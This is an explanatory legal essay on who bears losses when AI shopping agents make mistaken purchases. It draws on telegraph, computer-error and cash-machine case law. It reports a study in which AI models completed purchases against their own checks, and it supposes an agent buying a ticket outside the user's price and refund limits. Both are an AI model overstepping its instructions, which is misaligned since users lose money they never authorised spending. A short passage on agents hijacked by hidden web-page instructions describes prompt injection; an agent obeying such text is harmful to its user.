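# Forecasting how courts will resolve the first disputes over AI agent transactions

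## What a dispute over an AI agent's purchase is about

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task, such as a purchase, choosing the steps itself. Older shopping software needs a person to place the order, but an agent can search, compare sellers, enter the card details and place the order based on one sentence its user typed hours or weeks earlier. Amazon, OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity have released tools that do this, and courts have barely begun to decide who bears the loss when one makes a mistake.

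*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, reports a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would hand over routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let software complete a purchase alone. That caution looks reasonable, because the sixteen AI models tested in the study went ahead with purchases even when the product was a poor match and even when their own check had found insufficient grounds to buy.

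Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book a refundable flight for under $400, but the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $1,400. The airline issues the ticket and charges the user's credit card. The user loses the whole $1,400 if they stay home, or at least $1,000 and the option to cancel for a refund if they fly anyway. Lawyers who write about agents often use travel examples. *Contracting by Agent*, a guide for companies from the law firm FBT Gibbons, puts a non-refundable fare that the user never reviewed at the top of its list of ordinary cases likely to prove hard.

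### What each party would argue

The user gave the instruction. The provider is the company that makes or runs the agent. The merchant, here the airline, sold the ticket. The bank that issued the card paid the airline under the rules of a card network such as Visa or Mastercard.

The user has the simplest story. The instruction contained two conditions, the agent broke both, and so nobody had permission to buy this ticket.

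The provider will point to its terms of service. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's note on travel bots, describes the usual terms, which state that the service is only a tool and not an agent, require the traveller to check every confirmation, and cap liability at what the customer paid for the service. A user who pays $20 a month might then recover very little of a $1,400 fare. The provider may also argue that the instruction was ambiguous (for example, about whether $400 meant each way) or that the user never switched on a spending limit. Morgan Lewis doubts that labels alone will decide such cases, and finds the duty to check everything least convincing when the company markets the product as hands-free.

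The airline received an order with a valid card and no visible warning sign, and it did not know about the $400 limit. In *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong*, the law firm FBT Gibbons acknowledges that commerce would not work if every seller had to work out what each buyer had told their software. It adds that a signal good enough for a seller to fill an order may not be good enough to make the user bear the whole loss.

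In the flight example, United Airlines could also argue that the passenger broke the contract by using an agent at all. In November 2026 United changed its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept with a ticket, to forbid the use of AI agents to make, modify or service one. The definition, which the travel blogger Ben Schlappig (2026) reprinted in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, covers semi-autonomous software even when the passenger approves its actions. Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, describes the move as the first by a US airline and reports United's warning that such tools "may result in unintended purchases". But the ban is one of the terms that the agent clicked through, so United must first show that those terms bind the user. An airline that forbids agents may also find it awkward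 to claim that it relied on one.

The bank will answer that the card was valid and that its customer handed it over. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to a person the cardholder sent shopping with the card, and reports that American Express was the only card provider protecting customers against an agent's wrong purchases as of November 2026. The bank may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), which covers a banking conference. A New York enforcement attorney said there that providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, but this is one official's opinion, not a rule.

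Much will depend on which records each party kept. FBT Gibbons lists those likely to decide these cases: the user's instruction, the settings at the moment of purchase, the agent's steps, the terms the merchant displayed and to whom, and the payment authorisation. If the provider did not keep the user's original instruction, the user's word is the only evidence of the $400 limit.

### The four legal questions

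These arguments run together four questions that a court would take apart, and the user can win on one and lose on the next.

Attribution is the rule that decides whose act, in law, the agent's act is. If a user sets a $400 limit and the agent buys a $1,400 ticket, attribution decides whether the user bought it or nobody did. Some statutes already rule out the defence that a contract needs a human at the keyboard. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that in Australia a contract does not fail merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The harder question is whether the purchase binds a user who asked for something else. Under American law, a human agent's deal binds the person who sent them if the agent had actual authority, meaning permission, or apparent authority, meaning that the sender's own conduct led the seller reasonably to believe in permission. A private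 $400 limit defeats actual authority but may not defeat apparent authority, since the airline never knew about it. A court that treats the AI agent as a mere tool attributes the purchase to the user without having to consider authority. A user who takes the flight knowing what the agent did has probably ratified the deal, meaning accepted it after the fact.

FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem*, however, argues that showing a linked account made a purchase does not prove its owner intended it. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, attributes the difficulty to the software itself. The owner of a conventional trading program intends, in a workable sense, whatever its fixed rules produce, but that idea may not extend to an AI that applies its own judgement. The flight instruction was at least precise, which helps the user because the intention is clear and the purchase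 contradicts it.

Assent means agreement to contract terms, as a court would recognise it. Suppose the purchase is the user's, but only the agent visited the page with the no-refund condition and perhaps a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration. Acceptance might be the user's first instruction, a standing setting in the app or the agent's click. Courts usually enforce online terms because the buyer had a chance to read them and went ahead, and FBT Gibbons argues that this reasoning is weaker when the buyer was never at the checkout. The firm (which drafted the article with the help of generative AI) still expects judges to hesitate before they strike out standard terms wholesale. That seems right, since a person who sends someone else to sign a contract is normally bound by it.

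The user may also ask the court to undo the deal for mistake. American courts generally allow this when a party was wrong about a basic assumption of the bargain and had not taken that risk, but only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. The airline had little reason to suspect a mistake, because airlines sell $1,400 tickets every day. People who make the same mistake themselves tend to lose. In decision DRN-5852119, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides complaints against financial firms, considered the case of a Mr H, who admitted that he had booked a non-refundable flight in error. The ombudsman found no breach of contract or misrepresentation and did not require PayPal to do anything more. But Mr H had signed a document containing the no-refund term before he paid, whereas no human signed anything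 in the agent's case. It is also unclear whether a software error counts as a mistake by a user whose own intention never changed.

The last issue is who bears the payment loss, which is decided separately from the airline's claim for the fare. A chargeback, which reverses a card payment under card-network rules without a court, can return the $1,400 to the user while the airline's claim survives in theory. American payment statutes, most of them older than online shopping, put most of the loss on the bank when a payment is an unauthorised transfer, meaning one the law treats as not approved by the account holder. Lawyers disagree about whether the flight purchase qualifies. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) argues that the dispute between user and bank is largely settled, because customers who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for the payments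 that result, and that the real uncertainty is between user and provider. FBT Gibbons considers the same rules less clear, since a consumer who enabled an agent in general could argue that they never authorised this particular charge. Goodwin represents many payment companies, which is a reason to trust its view about the banks slightly less.

The lawyer Frances Coyle writes in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (2026) that a UK customer who authenticates a payment is ordinarily bound by it, regardless of who or what filled the basket. Credit-card issuers commonly suspend a disputed charge while they investigate, but a customer who paid by bank transfer has to try to recover the money. The user's only claim against the agent's provider would often be for a badly performed service, with remedies such as repeat performance or a price reduction. Coyle thinks these remedies are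 inadequate for expensive or irreversible purchases.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats what it calls the "errant agent problem" as less serious, because existing e-commerce checks already stop many bad orders. For instance, a purchase above the buyer's credit limit fails. Such a limit protects against the $50,000 error, but a $1,400 fare would pass most such checks.

### If an outsider hijacked the agent, or the airline misquoted the fare

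A hijacked agent is one that an outsider has tricked or taken over, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page. If a thief stole the user's credentials and bought the ticket, the old rules on fraud fit well enough, because the user delegated nothing to the thief. They fit less well when the user's own agent obeys the hidden instructions, because the user did delegate to it, the credentials were valid, and the bank's records may look the same as for any other purchase. UK rules reimburse people whom fraudsters deceive into sending money, but Coyle points out that these rules assume a human was deceived. When the fraudster deceives the software, the payment may remain legally authorised although the consumer exercised no judgement when it went through. Hijacking also shifts attention to the provider, since the user can ask why the agent followed a stranger's instructions.

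Now suppose that the agent did its job, but the airline's software offered a refundable fare of $390 and then charged $1,400. The dispute is then about which price the airline agreed to, not what the user authorized. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme handled a similar dispute in *Bank overlooked key element of customer's complaint* (2026). A customer said that a merchant's app had shown one amount for his tickets and that he had paid more. His bank refused a chargeback because the tickets were non-refundable. The scheme considered that the bank should have asked whether the charge matched the price in the app. The price shown is harder to prove when an agent makes the purchase, because no person saw the screen.

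The error can also favour the buyer. If the airline's software sells a $1,400 seat for $14, the airline pleads mistake. Since 2015, according to the travel site The Points Guy, American regulators have let airlines cancel and refund a fare that they can show to be a mistake, provided that they repay what the passenger spent in reliance on the ticket. The rule does not help a passenger whose own software made the error.

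### How a new question becomes settled law

The flight dispute would be a case of first impression, meaning that no binding earlier decision answers its legal question. The trial judge decides by reasoning from the most similar earlier cases. That ruling settles the dispute between the parties unless the loser appeals, and other judges may follow it or ignore it. On appeal, the appeals court's published decision binds the trial courts beneath it, which for a federal appeals court are those in its region of the country. An appeals court elsewhere can read the law differently. Lawyers call this disagreement a split, and the US Supreme Court may resolve it if the question is one of federal law.

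However, contract law in the United States is mostly state law. Each state's highest court has the final say on that state's law, and a federal judge who meets an open question has to predict what that court would say. States can therefore disagree indefinitely unless their legislatures pass matching statutes. A legislature, or a regulator with the power to make binding rules, can also act before any court has ruled, though judges may then spend years interpreting the text. Disputes that end in a chargeback, a settlement or private arbitration create no precedent, and FBT Gibbons expects many of the first serious fights over agents to be ordinary payment disputes.

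Early rulings on new technology are often preliminary, and preliminary rulings deserve less weight. A company that believes a rival is harming it can ask the judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the trial. The judge decides quickly, on partial evidence, whether the company will probably win and whether it would suffer lasting harm in the meantime. After a full trial, the same judge may conclude the opposite. In Amazon v. Perplexity, a dispute over a shopping agent's access to Amazon's store, a court granted such an order in March 2026 and an appeals court cancelled it in August (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder?*, 2026). Before the reversal, the law firm FBT Gibbons had presented the March order as authority that a merchant's ban overrides a user's permission.

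In the forecasts that follow, a question counts as settled when two or more appellate courts agree on the answer and none disagrees, or when a statute or binding rule answers it. Trial court rulings don't count toward this test, and one appeals court's ruling is not enough on its own. The August decision was the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the federal hacking statute, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), so that question is also still open. The test is somewhat crude, but anyone can check it by counting.

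### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class is a set of similar past cases that a forecaster uses as a starting point. For example, the time that the last twenty kitchen renovations took is usually a better guide to how long the next one will take than the builder's plan, which leaves out unforeseen delays. For disputes over AI agents' purchases, the reference class can include cases about the telegraph, cash machines, electronic signatures, click-wrap terms (online conditions that a buyer accepts with a click) and trading algorithms. Each of these innovations put a machine between the parties to a deal and raised a question that existing cases did not quite answer.

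Suppose, for illustration, that four of those five had needed more than ten years to get from a first ruling to settled law. A forecaster would then start at about 80% for AI agents needing as long. That figure is uncertain because reading just one of the five differently would move it by twenty points, and counting only consumer disputes would also change it. The forecaster would then adjust for what is new. A telegraph company could garble an order, but it did not choose the goods, as an AI agent may. On the other hand, a judge deciding the dispute over the $1,400 ticket can draw on all the earlier answers, which the judges in the telegraph cases could not.

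## Garbled telegrams and early computer errors, 1850s to 1970s

A merchant who traded by telegraph handed a written message to a clerk, who tapped it out to the next clerk down the line. The last clerk wrote out a copy for the addressee. An error along the way could turn the message into an offer the merchant had never made, and judges had to decide whether the merchant was bound by it. The $1,400 plane ticket raises much the same question, with an AI agent in place of the clerks.

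The earliest reported ruling on a garbled message seems to be from Louisiana in 1852. The case summaries printed with *McColl v. Western Union Telegraph Co* describe a price list that was sent with oats at fifty-six and arrived with oats at sixty-six. The judge awarded only the price of the telegram. The sender had not explained the message, so the operator could not tell whether the numbers meant dollars or bushels, or how much money depended on them.

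### Who must honour a garbled offer

In Henkel v Pape (1870), an English buyer telegraphed an order for three rifles, but the telegraph clerk sent "the" instead of "three". The seller shipped fifty because the buyer had earlier asked about that many. The court held that the buyer was bound to buy only three, since the clerk had authority to send only the buyer's own words.

A court in Maine gave the opposite answer in 1887, in *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co*. A lumber dealer in Bangor had offered a buyer in Philadelphia 800,000 laths (thin strips of wood) at "two ten", meaning $2.10 per thousand, but Western Union dropped the word "ten". The buyer accepted at once and insisted on paying $2.00 even after their letters revealed the mistake. The dealer shipped the laths at that price and sued Western Union for the missing ten cents per thousand, or $80.

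The company replied that the dealer had caused his own loss, because he was not bound by an offer he never made and need not have shipped anything. Emery had to decide whether the dealer was bound before he could set the damages, and he admitted that either answer would be hard on somebody innocent. He put the loss on the party who chose the telegraph, because a person making an offer can choose among many ways to send it, while the person receiving it has no say in how it arrives. He also thought business would slow down badly if buyers could not safely act on the telegrams they received.

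Emery set two limits on this rule. A receiver who has reason to suspect an error may have to ask before acting, and the rule does not cover forged messages, because the supposed sender never used the telegraph. In the flight example, his reasoning favours the airline, since the user chose to shop through software. However, an order for 140 seats might have obliged the airline to ask. Hijacked agents do not fit clearly under either Emery's rule or his exception for forgeries.

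Two years after *Ayer*, Tennessee's highest court rejected the same argument in *Pepper v. Telegraph Co*. Memphis dealers had quoted a carload of meat at $6.60 per hundred pounds, but the telegram that reached the brokers in Birmingham gave the price as $6.30. The brokers refused to pay more, and the dealers lost $75.

Folkes reasoned that the two sides had never agreed on a price, because one wrote $6.60 and the other read $6.30. The wrong price could bind the dealers only if the telegraph company was their agent, and he thought it was not. Senders hand over a written message and do not control how the company's staff transmit it, which makes the company an independent contractor, and people who hire an independent contractor are not usually liable for its negligence. Receivers know they are reading a copy and can sue the company if they lose money by relying on a false one. He also feared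 that the opposite rule could ruin a sender over a single wrong word.

Emery's argument is stronger where the receiver could not have detected the error, as was the case with most telegraph errors. Folkes's argument is stronger on control. The user of an AI agent falls between the two, since they can often set a spending limit but cannot supervise each step the software takes.

### Why American courts stayed divided

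The disagreement lasted because this was state law, so no single court could end it, and because merchants rarely fought each other over a garbled price. In the Maine and Tennessee cases, and in an earlier Georgia case over turpentine, the seller gave way to the buyer and sued the telegraph company for the difference. The Georgia judges thought that a merchant who refused would lose standing in the trade. In these suits, courts considered whether the message bound the sender only as a step in working out what the company owed.

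Many of the supposed precedents decided which piece of paper counted as the original for evidence, the one the sender wrote or the one the receiver got. Later judges cited those rulings as if they had settled who was bound. Folkes reviewed each of the American cases and concluded that only Georgia's had directly held a sender to a garbled message. He appears to have missed *Ayer*, a Maine decision that had done so two years earlier. The Harvard Law Review had already noted in its first volume that *Ayer* agreed with the American authorities and conflicted with the English authority.

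Courts were still divided in 1918, when McCulloch decided *Des Arc Oil Mill v. Western Union Telegraph Company*, an Arkansas dispute over 850 tons of cotton seed. The seller's code word for $64 a ton arrived as the code word for $63. The buyer telephoned to accept, and neither side mentioned the price. When the discrepancy came out, the telegraph company wrongly assured the seller that it had sent the message correctly. McCulloch ruled that the sender was bound and called this the majority view, citing eight cases for it and three, from Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, against it.

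That majority is smaller than it appears, because Folkes had already examined three of the eight cases and found that none held a sender to a garbled price. Two involved no error. In the third, a florist had received an order for two hundred bouquets instead of two, and sued the telegraph company rather than the customer. Without those three, the count is five to three, plus Arkansas.

The choice between Emery's rule and Folkes's often mattered little if the telegraph company had to pay, but much more if it did not. Under Emery's rule, the seller delivered at the wrong price and claimed the difference from the company. Under Folkes's, the seller could take the goods back, but Folkes accepted that selling at the wrong price might be cheaper, for example when freight both ways would cost more than the difference.

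### The limits that telegraph companies printed on their forms

Western Union printed its terms on its message forms. Senders could pay 50% extra to have a message "repeated", meaning telegraphed back to the first office for comparison. For an unrepeated message, the company would pay no more than the price of the telegram for any mistake, even one caused by its own staff's negligence. For a repeated message, it accepted liability up to fifty times the price. It sold insurance beyond that for 1% or 2% of the sum at risk, depending on distance, and accepted no liability for errors in messages written in cipher.

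England's Court of Common Pleas upheld a limit of this kind in 1855, in *MacAndrew and Others v The Electric Telegraph Company*. American judges disagreed about such limits for decades. Judge Breese wrote the leading decision against the companies in 1871, in *Tyler, Ullman & Co. v. Western Union Telegraph Co*, after an order to sell 100 shares reached a broker as an order to sell 1,000. The Illinois court reasoned that the customer had already paid for a correct message and so received nothing in exchange for giving up the right to damages. In Maine, Judge Emery struck out the clause because telegraph companies held public privileges and had complete control of their staff and equipment. He saw no reason for them to charge extra to guard against their own carelessness.

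The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the telegraph company in *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Company* in 1894. Frank Primrose, a Philadelphia wool merchant, had telegraphed his agent in Kansas in a private code in which "bay" meant "I have bought". Between two Kansas offices "bay" became "buy", a difference of one dot in telegraph code. The agent bought about 300,000 pounds of wool, and Primrose lost more than $20,000. He had paid $1.15 for the message and had not asked for it to be repeated back.

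Justice Gray, writing for the majority, treated the clause as a choice between two prices, not as an escape from responsibility. His answer to Breese was that the ordinary fee bought transmission at the sender's risk. Repeating the message would have cost Primrose about 58 cents and would have exposed the mistake. Gray also distinguished telegraph companies from railways, which can see the goods they carry and estimate their value, while a telegraph clerk cannot tell what a message is worth. Primrose testified that he did not remember reading the terms, but Gray held him to them because he kept a pad of the forms in his office and had signed just above a line telling him to read them.

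Primrose would have lost even without a clause limiting liability, because damages for breach of contract cover only losses that both sides could have foreseen, and he had deliberately made his message meaningless to the company. Two justices dissented. The decision also had a gap, because repeating a message did not provide full cover. Even if Primrose had paid for the repeat, he would have been entitled to less than $100 unless he had also bought insurance, which would have cost about $400 for $20,000 of cover.

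State courts did not all follow *Primrose*, and judges disagreed about which rule most courts had adopted. Folkes wrote in 1889 that the overwhelming weight of authority was against clauses limiting a telegraph company's liability where the company had been negligent. Gray found a great preponderance in their favour in 1894, and McCulloch again found the weight of authority against them in 1918. Forecasters should probably count the cases themselves before relying on a judge's statement of the majority rule.

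Congress ended the argument indirectly in 1910, when it placed telegraph companies under the Interstate Commerce Act, which regulated railway rates, and expressly allowed different rates for repeated and unrepeated messages. McCulloch thought this gave regulators power over prices but left negligence law unchanged. Writing for the Supreme Court in 1919, Chief Justice White took a different view and read the Act as requiring equal and uniform rates for interstate messages.

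*Western Union Telegraph Company v. Esteve Brothers & Company* (1921) reached the U.S. Supreme Court after a cotton firm's head office in Barcelona cabled New Orleans to sell 200 bales and Western Union delivered an order to sell 2,000. The firm lost $31,095. Unlike Primrose, the senders had not used a form that stated the liability limit, and they did not know that the company had filed its terms with the federal regulator. The lower courts therefore awarded the full loss. The Supreme Court cut the award to $4.65, Western Union's share of the fee.

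Justice Brandeis explained that the limit was part of the rate, and that the law required the same rate for everyone. Paying the cotton firm in full would have favoured it over all the other customers who had paid the cheap rate and carried the risk. Whether the senders had agreed to the limit no longer mattered. A customer who thought it unreasonable had to complain to the regulator. Brandeis left open whether the higher limit on repeated messages was valid, because the firm had not paid for a repeat. Two justices again dissented.

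The federal rule overrode even the law of states that had long rejected such limits. The Tennessee Court of Appeals (1926) limited a customer's recovery to $500 for an undelivered interstate telegram, although Tennessee judges had rejected the companies' printed limits before 1889. No comparable federal rate system covers AI agents, so the liability caps in AI providers' terms of service have roughly the same legal status that Western Union's clause had before 1910.

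### The first computer errors

Computers raised an easier question, because the company that blamed the machine was usually the one running it. In 1969 Kentucky's highest court ruled against Ford Motor Credit, which had repossessed the car of a customer who was up to date with his payments. The lender blamed a computer, and the court rejected that defence.

The case lawyers remember is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (Murrah, 1972), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Kansas. Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, then went to see the agent and told him about the accident.

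The agent collected the cheque at about 1 p.m. and forwarded it to the regional office, but did not mention the accident or the time of payment. State Farm's computer processed the payment in the usual way and reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, 44 minutes before the accident. By October 6 a claims adjuster and a claims superintendent both knew what had happened and doubted that Bockhorst was covered. The company nevertheless sent him the reinstated policy on October 10 and waited until November 18 to tell him that it would not pay.

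State Farm argued that nobody can insure against an accident that has already happened. Murrah answered that this rule protects insurers from customers who hide the accident, and Bockhorst had hidden nothing. An insurer that knows about a loss may choose to cover it.

State Farm also argued that it had made no such choice. Under Kansas law a party waives a right only by giving it up intentionally, with full knowledge of the facts, and State Farm said that its computer had issued the policy automatically. The division that issued it had learned of the accident only after the payment was in the system. Murrah treated the company as knowing what its employees collectively knew, whichever division they worked in. He wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and found that the reinstatement was avoidable because State Farm conceded that a note from the agent about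 the accident would have kept the payment out of the computer.

Lawyers can easily read too much into that line. The court found that several State Farm employees knew about the accident before the policy went out, so the ruling does not show how the court would have decided if nobody had known. Murrah's reasoning also depended on the assumption that a computer does only what its programmers tell it. That assumption was sound for an insurance system in 1969 but is weaker for an AI agent that chooses its own steps. State Farm was also using its own computer, whereas most users of AI agents rely on another company's software, as Ayer and Primrose relied on Western Union.

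### The dates

Telegraph operators began taking paid messages from the American public in about 1845, on the line between Washington and Baltimore, and the first reported ruling on a garbled message came in 1852. The limit on telegraph companies' liability for interstate and foreign messages was settled in 1921, 69 years after that ruling. English judges decided in 1870 that a garbled telegram did not bind its sender. American judges probably never settled that question, since three state high courts still disagreed with the majority in 1918.

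Businesses began using computers for their accounts in the early 1950s, and the Kentucky ruling of 1969 is among the first on a computer error. If that ruling and *Bockhorst* both decided whether a company can escape responsibility by blaming its own computer, American courts had settled the question by 1972.

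## Cash machine fraud, 1969 to the 1990s

Most histories count the machine Chemical Bank opened on Long Island in 1969 as the first cash machine in the United States. A customer inserts a plastic card, types a secret personal identification number (PIN) and takes the money. No employee sees who makes the withdrawal. If the customer later denies making it, the bank can show only that a machine accepted the right card and PIN.

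When a customer denies making a withdrawal, they may be lying or may have forgotten it. A relative may have borrowed the card, a thief may have watched the customer type the code, a bank clerk may have issued a second card, or the computer may have charged the wrong account. The bank's record can look the same in every case. State Farm and Ford Motor Credit had blamed their own computers for a mistake, but in a cash machine dispute the bank insisted that its computer was right. The customer, who knew nothing about how it worked, had to persuade a judge otherwise.

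### Before Congress acted

People who sue normally have to prove their case, so customers had reason to expect to lose. Judges had faced a similar problem when customers swore they had put cash in a night safe and the bank never found it. In *Porter v. Citibank, N. A* (Lehner, 1984), the judge recalled that most courts let such customers recover the money if their testimony was convincing. A minority refused because they feared invented claims. One New York judge had called it "sheer folly" to allow these suits on a customer's word alone.

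*McEvans v. Citibank, N.A.* (1978), decided by the Civil Court of the City of New York, seems to be the first reported ruling on a cash machine. It also concerned a deposit. Audrey McEvans put $600 in cash into a machine, and Citibank denied receiving it. She won, but only because the bank had broken its own published rule that a second employee must watch each envelope being opened.

In 1974 Congress created a commission to study electronic payments. Senator William Proxmire wanted to halt the spread of the new systems until Congress had reviewed the commission's report, but Congress refused and let the banks keep experimenting. The final report appeared in October 1977, and Marmarellis quoted it at length in *Judd v. Citibank* (1980). The commission proposed that customers should owe nothing for an unauthorised withdrawal unless the bank proved that they had written the PIN on the card,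 kept the two together, or voluntarily let the thief have them. In any lawsuit, the bank would have to prove that there had been no error.

### The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act on November 10, 1978, and left the details to the Federal Reserve, whose rules are known as Regulation E. According to a Federal Reserve (1978) press release, the limits on customers' liability took effect on February 8, 1979, and most of the remaining provisions on May 10, 1980.

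A withdrawal or payment is an unauthorised transfer under the Act if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority, the customer got no benefit from it, and the customer had not given that person the card, code or other means of access to the account.

Lawyers often call the last condition the furnishing exception. Suppose a customer gives a friend her card and PIN to withdraw $20, and the friend withdraws $200. The bank can charge her the whole $200 unless she had told the bank that the friend no longer had permission. The exception matters for AI agents because their users hand over payment details on purpose.

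The Act also changed who has to prove what. The customer must offer some evidence that the transfer was unauthorised, and the bank must then prove that it was authorised. A bank that cannot prove this can still charge the customer a limited amount, but only if it had already explained the customer's liability and how to report a loss.

The limit depends on how quickly the customer reports the loss. A customer who reports it within two business days of learning that the card is missing pays at most $50. After that, the limit is $500. If a statement shows an unauthorised withdrawal and the customer does not report it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, there is no limit on the customer's liability for later withdrawals that a report would have prevented.

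*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton 2025) gives an example that reaches all three steps. A thief steals a card on January 1, and the customer learns of it that day. The thief withdraws $100 on January 2 and $600 on January 6. The bank sends a statement on January 30, the thief withdraws another $400 on April 10, and the customer calls the bank on April 11. The customer owes $50 of the first withdrawal, $450 of the second and all of the third, for a total of $900. The table also shows what the customer would have owed if they had called sooner.

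| Customer calls on | Stolen by then | Customer pays | Bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 3 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| January 31 | $700 | $500 | $200 |
| April 11 | $1,100 | $900 | $200 |

Carelessness does not change these limits. A customer who wrote the PIN on the card pays no more than one who memorised it. Congress dropped the commission's list of careless acts but kept its idea that people who report late should pay for later thefts. It also barred banks from raising the limits in their contracts, whereas Western Union had for decades used a printed clause to move the loss to the customer.

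The bank must also investigate each complaint, refund the customer provisionally if the investigation takes a long time, and explain its findings in writing. In *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*, Patrick McKenzie, a finance writer who once worked for the payments company Stripe, compares this to a private court in which the bank is prosecutor, defendant and judge, and is guilty by default.

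### The New York judges

Dorothy Judd sued Citibank for $800 withdrawn from her account on the afternoons of February 26 and March 28, 1980. She testified that she had been at work both times and produced a letter from her employer. She had never lent the card or written down the code. Her husband had a card for the same account, but the bank had not activated it.

Citibank produced computer printouts of the withdrawals, a statement about its security measures and the testimony of a branch manager. The manager said that only the customer knew the code and that nobody, including bank staff, could get it out of the computer. But he was not a computer expert, and he admitted that the machines sometimes broke down.

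Judge Marmarellis asked "who (or what) to believe, the person or the machine?" He found Judd credible and pointed out that nobody could cross-examine a printout. He refused to rule that a believable witness contradicted by a machine faces "an unmeetable burden of proof", and Judd got her money back, though he never found out how it had left the account. He might have ruled for the bank if it had had a better witness or if Judd had had no alibi.

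The judge also wrote that he looked forward to legislation on the burden of proof. He seems not to have known that Congress had passed such a law two years earlier, and that its section on the burden of proof had been in force for a year when the money disappeared. Others probably did not know either, since the Federal Reserve had expected most card users not to learn about their liability until after May 1980, when banks had to start telling them.

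A second New York judge, Alan LeVine, made the same mistake in 1981. He used the 1977 report, which he noted had not become law, to help decide two more claims against Citibank. One customer, Feldman, had withdrawn $50 from one machine, and 37 seconds later the machine beside it paid out $200 from his account. LeVine recognised a trick that newspapers had described, in which a thief watches a customer type the code and then talks them into putting the card into the next machine. He concluded that Feldman had fallen for it and ruled for the bank.

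The other customer, Beverly Pickman, claimed $770 and recovered $150. LeVine awarded her the amount of the first disputed withdrawal, siding with the person over the machine where either might be at fault. He refused the rest because she had seen that withdrawal on her February statement and told nobody until May. The 60-day rule in the Act might have led to much the same result.

Ognibene v. Citibank, also from 1981, involved the same trick but had the opposite outcome. Ognibene withdrew $20 at 5:41 p.m. on August 16. A man on the customer service telephone between the two machines pretended to be reporting a fault and asked to try Ognibene's card in the other machine. Citibank's records showed withdrawals of $200 there at 5:42 and 5:43.

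Citibank argued that the furnishing exception applied because Ognibene had allowed the man to use his card. Judge Mara Thorpe, who did apply the Act, disagreed because a withdrawal needs both the card and the code, and Ognibene had handed over only the card. The man had got the code by watching him type it. The bank already knew about the trick and in June had put up signs asking customers not to let anyone use their card for another transaction. But the signs gave no reason, and a customer who had told nobody the code would see little danger in lending the card for a moment. She added that Citibank had set up the system and could make it safer, so it should bear the loss. Citibank also could not prove that it had given Ognibene the required notices, so it could not charge him even the first $50, and he recovered the full $400.

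Thorpe's reading is sensible but not the only possible one, because the exception covers someone who furnishes a "card, code, or other means of access". The current regulation, in *§ 1005.2 Definitions* from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, lists debit cards and PINs separately as examples of an access device. A bank could therefore argue that the exception applies when a customer gives away either one. The Act also leaves room for argument when a fraudster persuades customers to send the money themselves. McKenzie reports that banks now refuse many such claims over Zelle, a payment service owned by a group of large banks, and thinks they are wrong to do so.

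In *Porter*, the customer said that the machines had charged him $500 and given him nothing. Bank staff had found one machine in balance after the first incident and $90 over after the second. But they admitted that the machines were out of balance once or twice a week, never by more than $100, and that a later customer sometimes received the previous customer's cash. Judge Lehner believed Porter and awarded him the $500. He did not mention the Act, which Congress had passed more than five years earlier. Of the four New York judges, all trial judges in the city's civil court, only Thorpe based his decision on the Act.

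### Britain, where the banks relied on their computers

Parliament passed no equivalent of the American Act. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, studied British cash machine fraud as an expert for customers suing their banks. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports that banks told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. One clerk issued himself an extra card for a Hastings woman's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe her, and the theft came to light only when the clerk confessed.

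Some customers faced criminal charges. In 1985 a teenage girl accused of stealing £40 from her father pleaded guilty because her lawyers thought she had no defence. It later turned out that the bank had made a clerical error.

The best-documented prosecution is of John Munden, a police constable near Cambridge with nineteen years' service. He came back from holiday in September 1992, found his Halifax Building Society account empty, and complained about six withdrawals totalling £460. The Halifax was satisfied that its computers were secure and concluded that his complaint was dishonest. Prosecutors charged Munden with attempting to obtain money by deception.

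Anderson was the defence's expert witness and published his notes of the trial in *CARD FRAUD AND COMPUTER EVIDENCE* (1994). The Halifax's technical evidence came from the man who had written its system in 1971 and still ran it. He had checked the central computer's records and found no error codes, but he had never visited the branch or investigated any of the Halifax's 150 to 200 other unresolved disputes. The cameras had not been working, and the branch could not find its records of the cash in the machines. The branch manager testified that Munden seemed convinced of his own story. In the prosecution's favour, the court heard that Munden's wife had lost a lawsuit over furniture two weeks before the withdrawals and had not told him. The magistrates convicted him in February 1994.

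Anderson was hardly neutral, but the appeal supported his view of the quality of the evidence. The prosecution produced a long report from the Halifax's accountants declaring the systems secure. The defence obtained a court order to inspect those systems but could not enforce it despite nine months of trying. Anderson's *John Munden is acquitted at last!* (1996) reports that the judge then excluded all evidence that came from the computers, leaving the prosecution without a case. The ruling made it harder to convict a customer on the bank's word, but did not decide who should bear the loss.

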